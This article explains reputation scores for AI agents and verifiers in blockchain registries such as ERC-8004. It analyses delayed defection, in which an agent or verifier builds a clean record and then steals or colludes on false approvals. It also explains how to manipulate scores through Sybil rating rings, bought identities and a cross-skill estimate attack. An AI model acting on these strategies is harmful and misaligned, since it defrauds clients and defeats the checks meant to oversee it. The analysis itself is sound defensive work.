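# Reputation scores for AI agents and verifiers, and the problem of delayed defection

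## What reputation scores for AI agents and verifiers are for

A reputation score is a number or summary computed from a party's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour. Online marketplaces such as eBay made such scores familiar. A buyer who will never meet the seller uses the seller's percentage of positive ratings to decide whether to pay. Developers are now building similar systems for AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that does work or trades for others and builds up a record under some identity. The identity is whatever the record attaches to, such as an account name, a registry number or a cryptographic address. Scores can also cover verifiers, which are people, programs or AI models that judge whether an agent's work is acceptable. Many sources call a verifier a "judge" or "evaluator".

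Much of the public work on this runs on blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator controls them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for the Ethereum blockchain with three public registries, for agents' identities, feedback about them, and independent checks of their work. The registries are meant to let people and programs choose agents from other organisations without any prior relationship. Their contracts have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in markets for AI agents.

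### A hire between strangers

Suppose a small company wants a bug fixed. Its agent finds a coding agent in a public registry. The two have never dealt with each other. The company's agent checks the coding agent's record, hires it for $200, and pays the money into escrow, where a program holds it until a stated condition is met. The coding agent submits a patch. After a verifier runs the tests, reads the change and approves it, the program pays the coding agent.

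The company's agent relies on the coding agent's record when hiring, and on the verifier's record when it makes payment depend on that verifier's approval.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim et al., 2026) is a draft payment standard with almost exactly this sequence. The client names the verifier when it creates the job. Once the agent has submitted its work, only the verifier can mark the job complete, which pays the agent, or reject it, which refunds the client. Neither side can appeal the verdict. The client cannot withdraw the money on its own, which protects the agent after it has started work. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger the refund.

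The draft also allows optional add-on programs to block the hiring of agents below a reputation threshold and to pick verifiers by reputation. In their security notes, Crapis and colleagues concede that a malicious verifier can approve or reject arbitrarily, and for high-value jobs they recommend relying on reputation or on a stake (money that a party deposits and forfeits if somebody proves misconduct). *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, uses both a verifier's reputation and its stake to determine whether it may take part in verification.

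The verifier's record arguably deserves more scrutiny than the agent's. A bad coding agent wastes some of the client's time if the verifier is good, but a bad verifier can pay out $200 for a worthless patch or deny a good agent its fee, and under the draft nobody can reverse either verdict. Yet early registries held less evidence about verifiers than about agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains only 980 feedback records from 197 client addresses, which gave clients a little evidence about agents. The registry for independent checks had no meaningful content, so clients could find almost no evidence about verifiers.

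The verifier's approval is a value-moving decision, meaning one that releases money, grants access or makes a verdict final. Giving an agent write access to the company's code is also a value-moving decision, but putting it on a shortlist is not. Several designs tie such decisions closely to reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents with little trust should work under transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation operate with minimal intervention. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) would similarly give a highly reputable agent more access to data and tools.

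The damage such a grant can do depends on the agent's or verifier's exposure, which is the most that others can lose across all its open jobs if it defects now. An agent with forty open jobs and $50 of client money in each has an exposure of $2,000, although each client sees only its own $50. A verifier's exposure is the total held in the escrows that its pending verdicts control.

### Selection and discipline

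Economists have studied the human version of this problem for decades, and they distinguish two things that a buyer cannot see. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, use the example of a client hiring a consultant. The client cannot tell in advance how clever the consultant is, which is called hidden information, or a hidden type. The client also cannot watch how hard the consultant works, which is called hidden action.

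A reputation score serves a different purpose in each case. When an agent's type is hidden, clients use the score for selection, looking at past results to learn about a trait the agent already has. An agent that has fixed many bugs, for example, is probably good at fixing bugs. Honesty can also be such a trait, if some agents keep their promises however strong the temptation to break them.

With hidden action, a reputation score is meant to discipline the agent, which can choose to do good or bad work and has a reason to do good work because misconduct would lose it future business. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis describe this as the logic of repeated games, in which buyers punish a cheat by staying away. A buyer's belief about the agent is then about what it will find worthwhile, and only indirectly about what it is like. In most real markets, buyers face both hidden action and uncertainty about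 the agent's character.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, measured selection and discipline separately. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving negative feedback to buyers, because sellers could use it to retaliate against critical ratings. The overall quality of the marketplace improved. Hui and colleagues attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to selection, as weak sellers left or lost market share, and the rest to discipline, as sellers improved their service. The split may be different among AI agents.

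A reputation score can lead a client to choose the wrong agent if it mostly reflects work unlike the job at hand. Chishti and colleagues imagine a client who needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, checked by automated tests. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, checked by human experts. A single overall score ranks the debugger higher, so the client hires the wrong agent. Keeping separate records for each kind of work would largely fix this.

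Better records do much less to discipline agents. An honest agent produces a long clean record, but so does a calculating agent for as long as honesty is more profitable than cheating. To tell them apart, a client would need to see how they respond to a serious temptation, which a run of small jobs may not include. The score can therefore be a fair summary of everything the agent has done and a good forecast of the next small job, but a poor guide to a job where the agent would gain far more by cheating.

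This makes delayed defection possible, in which an agent or verifier behaves well long enough to win trust, then betrays it when the gain is large. Delayed defection takes several forms, some of which do not require a plan from the start.

In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, Tadelis gives the example of a seller who offers an item online for $15. The buyer values it at $25 and pays first, and shipping costs the seller $5. Some sellers are honest and always ship. Others are opportunistic and care only about their own profit, so if there is just one sale, they keep the $15 and ship nothing. The buyer gains $10 from an honest seller and loses $15 to an opportunistic one. If a share *p* of sellers is honest, the purchase is worth the risk only if 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, so at least 60% of sellers must be honest.

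Now let the same two people trade once in each of two months. A seller who cheats in the first month takes $15 and loses the customer. A seller who ships in the first month makes $10, and the buyer concludes that the seller is honest and pays again. The seller then keeps the second $15 without shipping. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next month. Waiting to cheat is at least as profitable as cheating immediately when 10 + 15δ ≥ 15, or δ ≥ 1/3. Few people would value a dollar next month at less than a third of a dollar today.

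The buyer here has drawn a wrong conclusion from a perfectly accurate record. Both kinds of seller ship in the first month, so the first parcel carries no information about which kind the buyer is dealing with. A buyer who had worked this out would be exactly as unsure after the first sale as before it. (With more than 60% of sellers honest, such a buyer would still pay the second time, and would sometimes still lose the money.)

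Reputation partly worked here, because the prospect of a second sale led a seller who would otherwise have cheated immediately to complete one honest transaction. Buyers are also more willing to risk a first purchase when they can walk away after a bad one. Tadelis calculates that a very patient buyer will take that risk when only three sellers in seven are honest, even if the buyer expects every opportunistic seller to cheat at once. Reputation disciplines sellers as long as they have enough future business to protect, but in the last month they have none.

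The same problem can arise even when an agent's future has no fixed end, because the size of the temptation can change too. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a market in which a better and longer record attracts more business. That gives the agent more future income to lose by cheating, but it also puts more of other people's money within the agent's reach. Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers involved and cannot be determined from a high score alone.

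Verifiers face the same choice. A verifier could judge small jobs accurately for a year and then approve one expensive but worthless delivery in return for a share of the payment. Chishti and colleagues list this kind of collusion, where agents and verifiers coordinate false approvals, among the problems their framework leaves open.

### What changes when the rated party is software

Human sellers usually have trouble taking on a new identity. Conventional platforms can ask for a verified bank card or business documents, keep the transaction history, and exclude people who misbehave. Some sellers still escape these controls. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a study of eBay, presents a model in which a first negative rating lowers a seller's reputation and effort, and sellers with worse records are more likely to leave and perhaps return under a new name.

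On an open registry, anyone can create a new address at little cost, so an agent's owner can abandon a damaged identity and start again under a new one. This is called an identity reset. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the protocol identity, which is the registry entry, from the economic identity, which is the person or firm that could be made to bear the consequences. The Ethereum registries supply only the protocol identity. A new identity is still worth less than an old one, because the owner has to win customers again with a thin record, and Gatta and colleagues count that slow rebuilding as part of the penalty for misconduct. If rebuilding is quick, the threat of a ruined reputation is a much weaker deterrent.

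This also harms honest newcomers. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2001 result by Friedman and Resnick that when anyone can enter freely under a fresh name, no stable arrangement does better than a "dues-paying" one, in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned trust.

Software can also change while its name stays the same. An agent consists of a language model, its operator's instructions, the tools it may use, its stored memory and the code that connects them. The operator can replace any of these at any time. In the original text of the Ethereum registry standard, an agent keeps its number when its owner changes the address and web domain behind it. Even without bad intent, a model provider may update a model without notice, and the agent's record then describes a system that is no longer in use. An AI verifier's measured accuracy can become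 outdated in the same way.

Conversely, agents with different names can run on the same model. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products, which found that most of them rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A client who spreads work over ten agents may find that all ten share the same weakness, and a verifier built on the same model as the agent it judges may miss that agent's errors.

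One owner can also operate under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the live registries on three blockchains and flagged as Sybils 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base. A flag is a statistical suspicion, so some of these reviewers may be genuine, but the ratings are unreliable even with a generous allowance for error. *AgentValve* cites a measurement by Xiong and colleagues that discarding the suspect reviewers' feedback left between 15.8% and 86.8% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain. Hidden common ownership also conceals how much one owner puts at risk. If twenty agents each have $500 at risk and one owner can make them all defect at once, the exposure to that owner is $10,000.

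Hu and colleagues conclude from facts like these that reputation is structurally unsuited to language-model agents. They compare scoring such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score attaches to a name, but whoever acts under that name may change from one meeting to the next. They add that an agent with fixed model weights does not suffer from a bad rating or learn from it in any lasting way, so sanctions don't work on it.

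The argument about swapped components is strong, and it mainly weakens the case for using scores in selection. The argument about sanctions seems weaker. Discipline requires somebody who compares future income with the gain from cheating, and the owner who collects the agent's fees can do that even if the agent doesn't mind being punished. Hu and colleagues accept that a costly enough identity, such as one with a large deposit attached, could make mass-produced identities uneconomical, though they regard this as economic regulation taking over from reputation. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a score can still be useful for an agent whose configuration is stable and whose owner has something to lose, though a registry entry alone establishes neither condition.

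### An agent with 300 clean jobs

An agent on an open marketplace might complete 300 jobs worth $20 each, earning $2 from each. It delivers what it promised every time, the verifiers approve the work, and no client complains, so its reputation score is excellent. A new client who has seen only that score then offers the agent a job that gives it control of $15,000.

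## Scoring an agent from its past work

The excellent score that the new client sees is computed from 300 jobs. The marketplace first decides what to record. In this example it records one success or failure per finished job, though it could also record late deliveries, refunds and disputes. The client, a verifier, or a program that ran the tests then reports the outcome. A formula combines the reports into a score, which is usually all a client sees when deciding whether to hire.

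The early choices can matter as much as the formula. For instance, the marketplace must decide whether to count a job as a success when the client never reports on it. If it does, the record fills with successes that nobody checked.

### Counting successes and failures

A plain percentage is a poor summary, because one clean job out of one and 300 out of 300 both give 100%. The beta reputation formula corrects for this:

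score = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A new agent scores 1/2, one clean job raises the score to 2/3, and eight clean jobs raise it to 0.9. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates between 0 and 1. A client who starts out considering every rate equally likely should end up with a belief of that shape after watching the jobs. The formula gives the average of this distribution, which is also the probability that the next job succeeds if every job is an independent draw with the same success rate.

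The agent with 300 clean jobs scores 301/302 = 0.997. Suppose it now takes the $15,000 and delivers nothing. The marketplace records one failure, and its score falls to 301/303 = 0.993. An honest agent with 100 clean jobs scores 101/102 = 0.990, so the thief still ranks above it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula counts the theft as one job in 301, even though it is worth two and a half times as much as the previous 300 jobs combined. The formula also assumes a constant success rate, which doesn't hold for an agent that chooses when to fail.

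Many designs give recent jobs more weight by using a forgetting factor, usually written λ, a number slightly below 1. Before adding each new outcome, the marketplace multiplies both the success count and the failure count by λ. The latest job then has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. In a long record these weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is the score's effective memory in jobs. With λ = 0.98, that is 50 jobs.

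Under this rule the agent scores 0.981 after 300 clean jobs and 0.961 after the theft. The fall is almost six times as large as before, but 0.961 would still satisfy most clients. The rule also caps the score at 51/52, or 0.981, no matter how long the agent's clean record is.

Forgetting helps more when an agent changes. If the operator swaps in a cheaper model after the 300th job and the agent then fails every second job, the plain formula still gives 326/352 = 0.93 after 50 more jobs, whereas the version with λ = 0.98 has dropped below 0.70. The drawback is that forgetting also reduces the weight of old thefts. After a hundred further clean jobs, the $15,000 theft counts as 0.13 of a failure.

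### Why the number of jobs belongs beside the score

An agent with three successes and no failures scores 4/5 = 0.80. An agent with 239 successes and 59 failures scores 240/300, which is also 0.80. The two records have the same level but very different depth, meaning the amount of evidence behind the score. On the beta formula's own assumptions, there is a 5% chance that the first agent's true success rate is below 0.47. For the second agent, there is a 5% chance that it is below 0.76. The score alone doesn't show this difference. A client who can survive an occasional bad job might hire either agent, but one who cannot should prefer the second.

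The remedy is to publish the number of ratings next to the score. A 2025 draft of the Ethereum standard by De Rossi and colleagues specifies a summary function that returns both the number of ratings and their average, though a hiring program can still ignore the number.

Forgetting old jobs limits how much evidence a score can rest on, as well as how high the score can go. If the scoring system has an effective memory of 50 jobs, an agent that has done 10,000 jobs has no more usable evidence than one that has done a few hundred.

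An agent's record also needs depth in the relevant kind of job. The example agent's 300 clean jobs make it 95% likely that its failure rate on ordinary $20 jobs is below 1%, but it has no record on jobs that put $15,000 within its reach.

### Weighting raters by their own standing

So far every report has counted equally, which is reasonable if a program checks each outcome. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, point out that the weight of such a record doesn't depend on who passes it on. A client's opinion is different, because the client may be careless, spiteful or invented. For example, an owner who controls twenty addresses can use nineteen of them to praise the twentieth.

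EigenTrust is the standard example of a score designed to deal with this. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published it in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where users download files from strangers and some files are fake. It gives a rating more weight when the rater has a high score.

To rate *j*, participant *i* subtracts the number of bad dealings it has had with *j* from the number of good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each of its ratings by their total so that they sum to 1. Each participant therefore has a fixed amount of trust to divide and can't gain influence by giving enormous ratings. The score of *j* is the sum, over all raters, of the rater's score times the share of trust that the rater gives to *j*.

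This definition is circular, because each score depends on the others. EigenTrust therefore starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. In every round, it also gives a fixed share of all trust to a few participants the designers already trust, such as the network's founders.

A small example shows what the reserved share is for. A marketplace operator is the only participant trusted in advance, and 20% of all trust is reserved for it. The operator has dealt only with agent A. Agent A gives 90% of its trust to the operator and, after one good experience, 10% to a stranger called R1. R1 and another agent, R2, have the same owner and praise only each other. The scores settle at 0.47 for the operator, 0.38 for A, 0.08 for R1 and 0.07 for R2.

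If A had never rated R1, both members of the ring would have scored zero, however highly they rated each other, which is an improvement on a simple average. But once A has rated R1, about 0.03 of trust flows into the ring in each round, and its members end up with 0.15 because they keep passing the same trust back and forth. The reserved share limits this multiplication to a factor of five here, but if only a tenth were reserved, the limit would be ten.

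Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can fully resist fake identities. A symmetric function, roughly, looks only at the pattern of who rated whom and treats no participant as special. The theorem doesn't apply to EigenTrust, because it treats some participants, chosen in advance, as special, but its scores can still be manipulated, as the ring shows. Someone also has to choose those participants, which is awkward for a registry that is supposed to need no central authority.

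Another weakness of EigenTrust is that it gives more weight to ratings from participants who supply good files, even though a good supplier may not rate others honestly. An agent with 300 clean jobs would therefore be an influential rater, and shortly before defecting, it could use its ratings to raise the score of its owner's next identity.

### Separate scores for separate skills

A separate score for each skill would keep a client from hiring an agent for a security audit based on its debugging record, but each score would rest on fewer jobs. An agent with 60 jobs spread over 12 skills has an average of five per skill.

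Xia and Wang study the natural compromise, which is to borrow evidence from related skills. If an agent is good at handling one payment app, it is probably good at another. For one target skill and one related skill, their formula comes to this:

estimate = (*n*₁*o*₁ + β*n*₂*o*₂) / (*n*₁ + β*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ is the number of jobs the agent has done on the target skill and *o*₁ is its average result on them, between 0 and 1. *n*₂ and *o*₂ are the same quantities for the related skill. The number β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a job on the related skill counts. If an agent has done two phone tasks with an average result of 0.5 and 24 note-taking tasks with an average of 0.9, then with β = 0.1 its estimate for phone tasks is (1 + 2.16)/(2 + 2.4) = 0.72.

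To find out when borrowing helps, Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills. They measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen agent is at a skill than the best agent available. When the agents differed greatly and each had done about one job per skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. When direct evidence was plentiful, borrowing made almost no difference. A fixed amount of borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse. Setting β as low as 0.1 gave nearly all of the benefit.

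They then used real logs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the result. In these logs, 14 agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B had each attempted the same 168 tasks. Sending every task to the best agent overall gave a success rate of 48.8%, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 54.2%.

This gain is probably somewhat overstated. Xia and Wang picked the winning agent for each app from the same log they then used to score the choice, so some winners will just have been lucky. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the average score improved by only 0.01, compared with 0.04 on the first set. These 14 agents shared four base models, so per-skill scores would presumably matter more in a market of real specialists.

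### How one cheap job captured another skill

The attack in the same study works without false reports. The attacker cannot do phone tasks but tries to get them assigned to it. It has never attempted one, so *n*₁ is zero, but it has done *B* note-taking tasks perfectly. Note-taking and phone results are strongly correlated among the honest agents (0.86). The attacker's estimated score for phone tasks is therefore (β*B* × 1)/(β*B*), which equals 1 whenever *B* is at least one and β is above zero.

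The discount for borrowed evidence cancels out when an agent has no other evidence. A note-taking task is meant to count for a tenth of a phone task, but the formula averages over whatever evidence exists, and the attacker has only one note-taking task. If that task is perfect, the attacker gets a perfect phone score, above every honest agent that occasionally fails.

Xia and Wang simulated this attack on the AppWorld logs. Regret rose from 0 to 0.9357, where 1 is the worst possible. That figure seems to cover phone tasks alone, because they define regret as an average over all skills, and losing one skill of several could not raise that average so much. An attacker that did 24 note-taking tasks caused no more damage than one that did a single task, and splitting the 24 among as many as six identities worked just as well. The attacker also distorted the test an operator would use to decide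 whether per-skill scores are worth having. A true benefit of 0.19 appeared as a loss of 0.06 when the attacker's perfect record counted towards the overall ranking.

They tried four defences:

- Estimating from the data how strongly the skills are related did not help, because the two skills really are related among honest agents.
- A cap on the borrowed contribution also failed.
- A detector that flagged agents with a perfect record on one skill and no record on the target identified every attacker without a false alarm, but regret stayed the same because nothing followed from the flag.
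- A rule that an agent may borrow nothing until it has attempted the target skill at least once brought regret back to 0.

An attacker can get around the last rule by attempting one phone task and failing it. The failure then counts against the attacker, which in the simulation needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win phone work again. After two or more failed attempts, 64 were not enough. Xia and Wang therefore claim only that the rule limits the attack.

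They also argue that no limit on the amount of evidence could have worked, since the amount cancels out. This is true of their formula, but only because it lacks the imaginary success and failure of the beta formula. With those added, and β still at 0.1, one perfect note-taking task would give a phone score of (0.1 + 1)/(0.1 + 2) = 0.52. To overtake an honest agent at 0.90, the attacker would need more than 80 perfect tasks instead of one, though an agent patient enough to do 300 small jobs could still manage that.

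All of this concerns agents that lack a skill. An agent that can do phone tasks would satisfy the rule about direct evidence by doing a few honestly, and could later steal from a client.

### ERC-8004, a public registry

The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 provides public infrastructure that others can use to build such scores. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number in the form of a transferable token, which points to a registration file with the agent's description, services and contact points. An owner can sell the token, and the agent's feedback goes with it, so a buyer with bad intentions could acquire a record of 300 clean jobs without having done any of them.

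The Reputation Registry stores feedback, and its rules changed considerably before launch. In the first draft, published by De Rossi and colleagues in August 2025, an agent authorised a client to give feedback by accepting its task, and ratings were stored in files outside the blockchain. A later draft put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the agent's signed permission. The live version requires no permission. Any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. The rating can be almost any number, and free-text tags indicate what it measures.

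If reviewers need the agent's permission, the agent could refuse to authorise clients who might complain, but without that rule, people who have never dealt with the agent could review it.

The third part, the Validation Registry, is for independent checks. In the later draft, an agent asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator returns a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof that a particular computation took place. As of mid-May 2026, this registry had no confirmed deployment on the main networks.

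De Rossi and colleagues deliberately left the hardest parts to others. The registry can average the ratings, but the requesting program must supply a list of trusted reviewers. Feedback may include proof of payment, but the contract neither requires nor checks it. The later draft acknowledges that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation and relies on other organisations to build systems for rating the reviewers. It also leaves the rewards and penalties for validators to whoever runs the validation service.

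Anyone who wants a usable score therefore has to make choices that the standard leaves open. An explorer run by Quicknode, a company that sells access to blockchain data, ignores withdrawn feedback, ratings outside the range 0 to 100, and ratings whose main tag isn't on its list of score-like tags. Another explorer could choose other tags and publish a different score for the same agent.

### What the registries contained

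In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event from launch to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two blockchains with much cheaper transactions, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. They also downloaded the files that the records pointed to and traced payments.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
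| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of feedback from suspected fake reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

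Most registrations had no meaningful content. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no registration file. Across all chains, 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, shared the same template description.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the average rating could serve as a guide to trust and found that it failed in four ways. First, the ratings do not all measure the same thing. Under the tag "review", some clients on Ethereum used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. On Base, 732 records reported revenue, with a mean of about 1,640, so an average over all tags would mix revenue with quality ratings.

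One extreme rating can also change an agent's average completely. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. The contract would have accepted a single rating of about −155,000, which would have reduced that mean to zero. Restricting ratings to the range 0 to 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still raise an average more slowly by adding perfect ratings. Lifting an agent with *n* ratings from a mean of *m* to 90 takes *n*(90 − *m*)/(100 − 90) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings and a mean of 85 needs two. Most agents had so few ratings that one perfect rating would have been enough for the median agent on each blockchain.

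At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task as evidence of real dealings. Some reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers looked for payments by reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% of them had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that agents commonly use for payment.

Finally, manipulation was cheap compared with the money involved. On Base, one rating cost $0.0027, while the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, 259 times as much. The comparison is a little loose, because an attacker who raises a score does not collect the agent's past income. The low median also shows how little money was at stake. The income figures leave out payments through escrow and shared wallets, so the true sums were larger, but there is no sign yet of a market where $15,000 jobs depend on these ratings.

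### How reliable the count of fake reviewers is

The 86.8% figure applies only to Base, where 24,822 of 28,592 rated agents had no feedback left. The figure for all three blockchains combined is 82.5%, mostly because Base has so many of the rated agents.

Both figures depend on how the researchers identified fake reviewers. They found the address that first sent money to each reviewer's address and traced those transfers back to a common source. They counted reviewers with the same source as one suspected group, even if the reviewers operated on different blockchains.

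This method can wrongly flag genuine reviewers as fake. Cryptocurrency exchanges pay many unrelated customers from the same address, and the study describes no step for excluding such addresses. A platform that creates wallets for its users would look similar. This error may have happened on Base, where 669 feedback records cited payments that led to real transfers, all but one of them into the same escrow contract. Yet 92.6% of the records with a claimed payment came from suspected fake reviewers, the same share as among the records without evidence. Either the owners of fake reviewers were paying real money through that escrow, or the method had flagged some ordinary customers.

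It can also miss fakes. The researchers excluded cases where the first money came from a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), because many unrelated users may use the same one. When they examined these cases separately, they found 80 addresses on Base that one operator had funded through a contract. Each address gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the addresses never did anything again.

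These doubts probably don't change the overall finding for BSC, where twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. Most of those ratings were exactly 70. Base had thousands of reviewers, so its 86.8% is better understood as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

Among agents that still had some feedback after the suspected reviewers' ratings were removed, those ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BSC. The BSC ratings look more like automatic filler than an organised effort to promote anyone.

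### Later counts and proposed repairs

OB-David's forum analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, extended the Ethereum count to 9 June 2026 and found about 34,000 registered agents. Of these, 95% had no client on record, and only 35 agents had more than four. Commenters objected that most dealings between agents happen outside the blockchain and that Ethereum's fees discourage people from recording them, so the count may understate real activity. Even if it does, people reading the scores still have little recorded history to go on. The beta formula would give an agent with two good ratings only 3/4.

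Combining records from several blockchains would give a score somewhat more data to draw on. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on the same forum, would give an agent one identity and one combined reputation score wherever it operates. But Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BSC and Base and found practically no relationship between the two scores (a rank correlation of 0.05). They recommend making the ratings on each blockchain reliable first, since manipulated ratings on the weakest blockchain would otherwise distort the combined score.

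The researchers propose changes to the standard to address the failures they measured. Each tag would have a fixed unit and range. The registry would use a median, or an average that excludes extreme values, and would limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. On Base, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each rating would have to refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify, and reviewers with the same funder would share one limit on their influence. The researchers also suggest that reviewers put down a stake. They sent their findings to the standard's proposers but have not built or tested these changes.

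The repairs would make it much harder to invent a record, but they would do little about the agent with 300 clean jobs, because real clients paid for those jobs and rated them honestly.

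## Scoring a verifier with balanced accuracy

An agent's record of 300 clean jobs is only as good as the verdicts behind it. A verifier that approved every submission without opening it would produce the same record for an agent that delivered rubbish. The obvious score for a verifier is accuracy, the share of verdicts that turn out to be right, but accuracy can rank a verifier that does nothing above one that does its job. (Any such score presupposes that somebody knows which submissions were really good, which is often the hardest thing to find out.)

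### The four outcomes of a verdict

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 submissions, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad. It rejects 40 of the bad ones and 95 of the good ones. The verifier's job is to catch bad work, so a bad submission is like a patient who has the disease in a medical test, and a rejection is like a positive result.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work (50) | 40 caught (true positives) | 10 missed (false negatives) |
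| Good work (950) | 95 wrongly rejected (false positives) | 855 rightly approved (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of bad work that the verifier rejects, and specificity is the share of good work that it approves. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

sensitivity = 40/50 = 0.80

specificity = 855/950 = 0.90

balanced accuracy = (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85

Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, contains the same information on another scale:

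J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 = 0.70

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier whose verdicts are unrelated to the quality of the work has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. For example, a verifier that rejects a random 30% of all work has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The verifier in the table has an accuracy of 89.5% (895 right out of 1,000). A verifier that approves everything has an accuracy of 95% (950 right out of 1,000), but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1.

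The selective verifier is better because its verdicts are informative. Before any verdict, the client knows only that 5% of submissions are bad. If the selective verifier rejects a submission, the chance that it is bad rises to 40/135, or about 30%, and if the verifier approves it, the chance falls to 10/865, or about 1%. Blanket approval leaves the chance at 5%, the same as skipping verification. The selective verifier does make more mistakes, 105 against 50, so following its verdicts is worthwhile only if a missed bad submission does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection (95/40), which is probably true of most work worth verifying.

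Balanced accuracy also stays the same when bad work becomes more or less common, because each of its two rates is calculated from only one kind of work. If half of the 1,000 submissions were bad, the selective verifier would catch 400 of the 500 bad ones and approve 450 of the 500 good ones. Its accuracy would drop to 85%, and the accuracy of the verifier that approves everything would drop to 50%, but their balanced accuracies would still be 0.85 and 0.5. Balanced accuracy can therefore be used to compare verifiers who serve markets with different shares of bad work.

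Some proposed verifier scores still use plain accuracy. In *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralised auditing of AI services, each human auditor's reputation moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after a vote that agrees with the consensus and a tenth of the way towards 0 after one that doesn't. If the consensus were always right and 95% of the work were good, the reputation of an auditor who approved everything would average 0.95, and that of the selective verifier 0.895. The selective verifier would also be more likely to lose money after an incorrect vote, because that risk is higher for auditors with a lower reputation.

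Many papers on AI judges treat good work as the positive class, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here. The swap does not change balanced accuracy.

### Judges that approve nearly everything

AI verifiers can approve almost everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge at exactly 96% and 25% would have an accuracy of 91% but a balanced accuracy of 60.5%.

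Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, but also approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. These rates give an accuracy of about 82% and a balanced accuracy of 0.69, so which judge is better again depends on the measure used. Voting helped only a little. A majority of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%.

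Newer judges are probably better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on JudgeBench, where a judge compares two answers and the labels show which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, agreed with the labels 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, agreed 96% of the time.

Other verifiers reject too much. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested language models on finding errors in financial statements. In 14 complete runs with the same checklist prompt, the share of error-free statements that the models wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, and in nine of the runs the models leaned heavily towards reporting errors. A verifier that rejects everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything.

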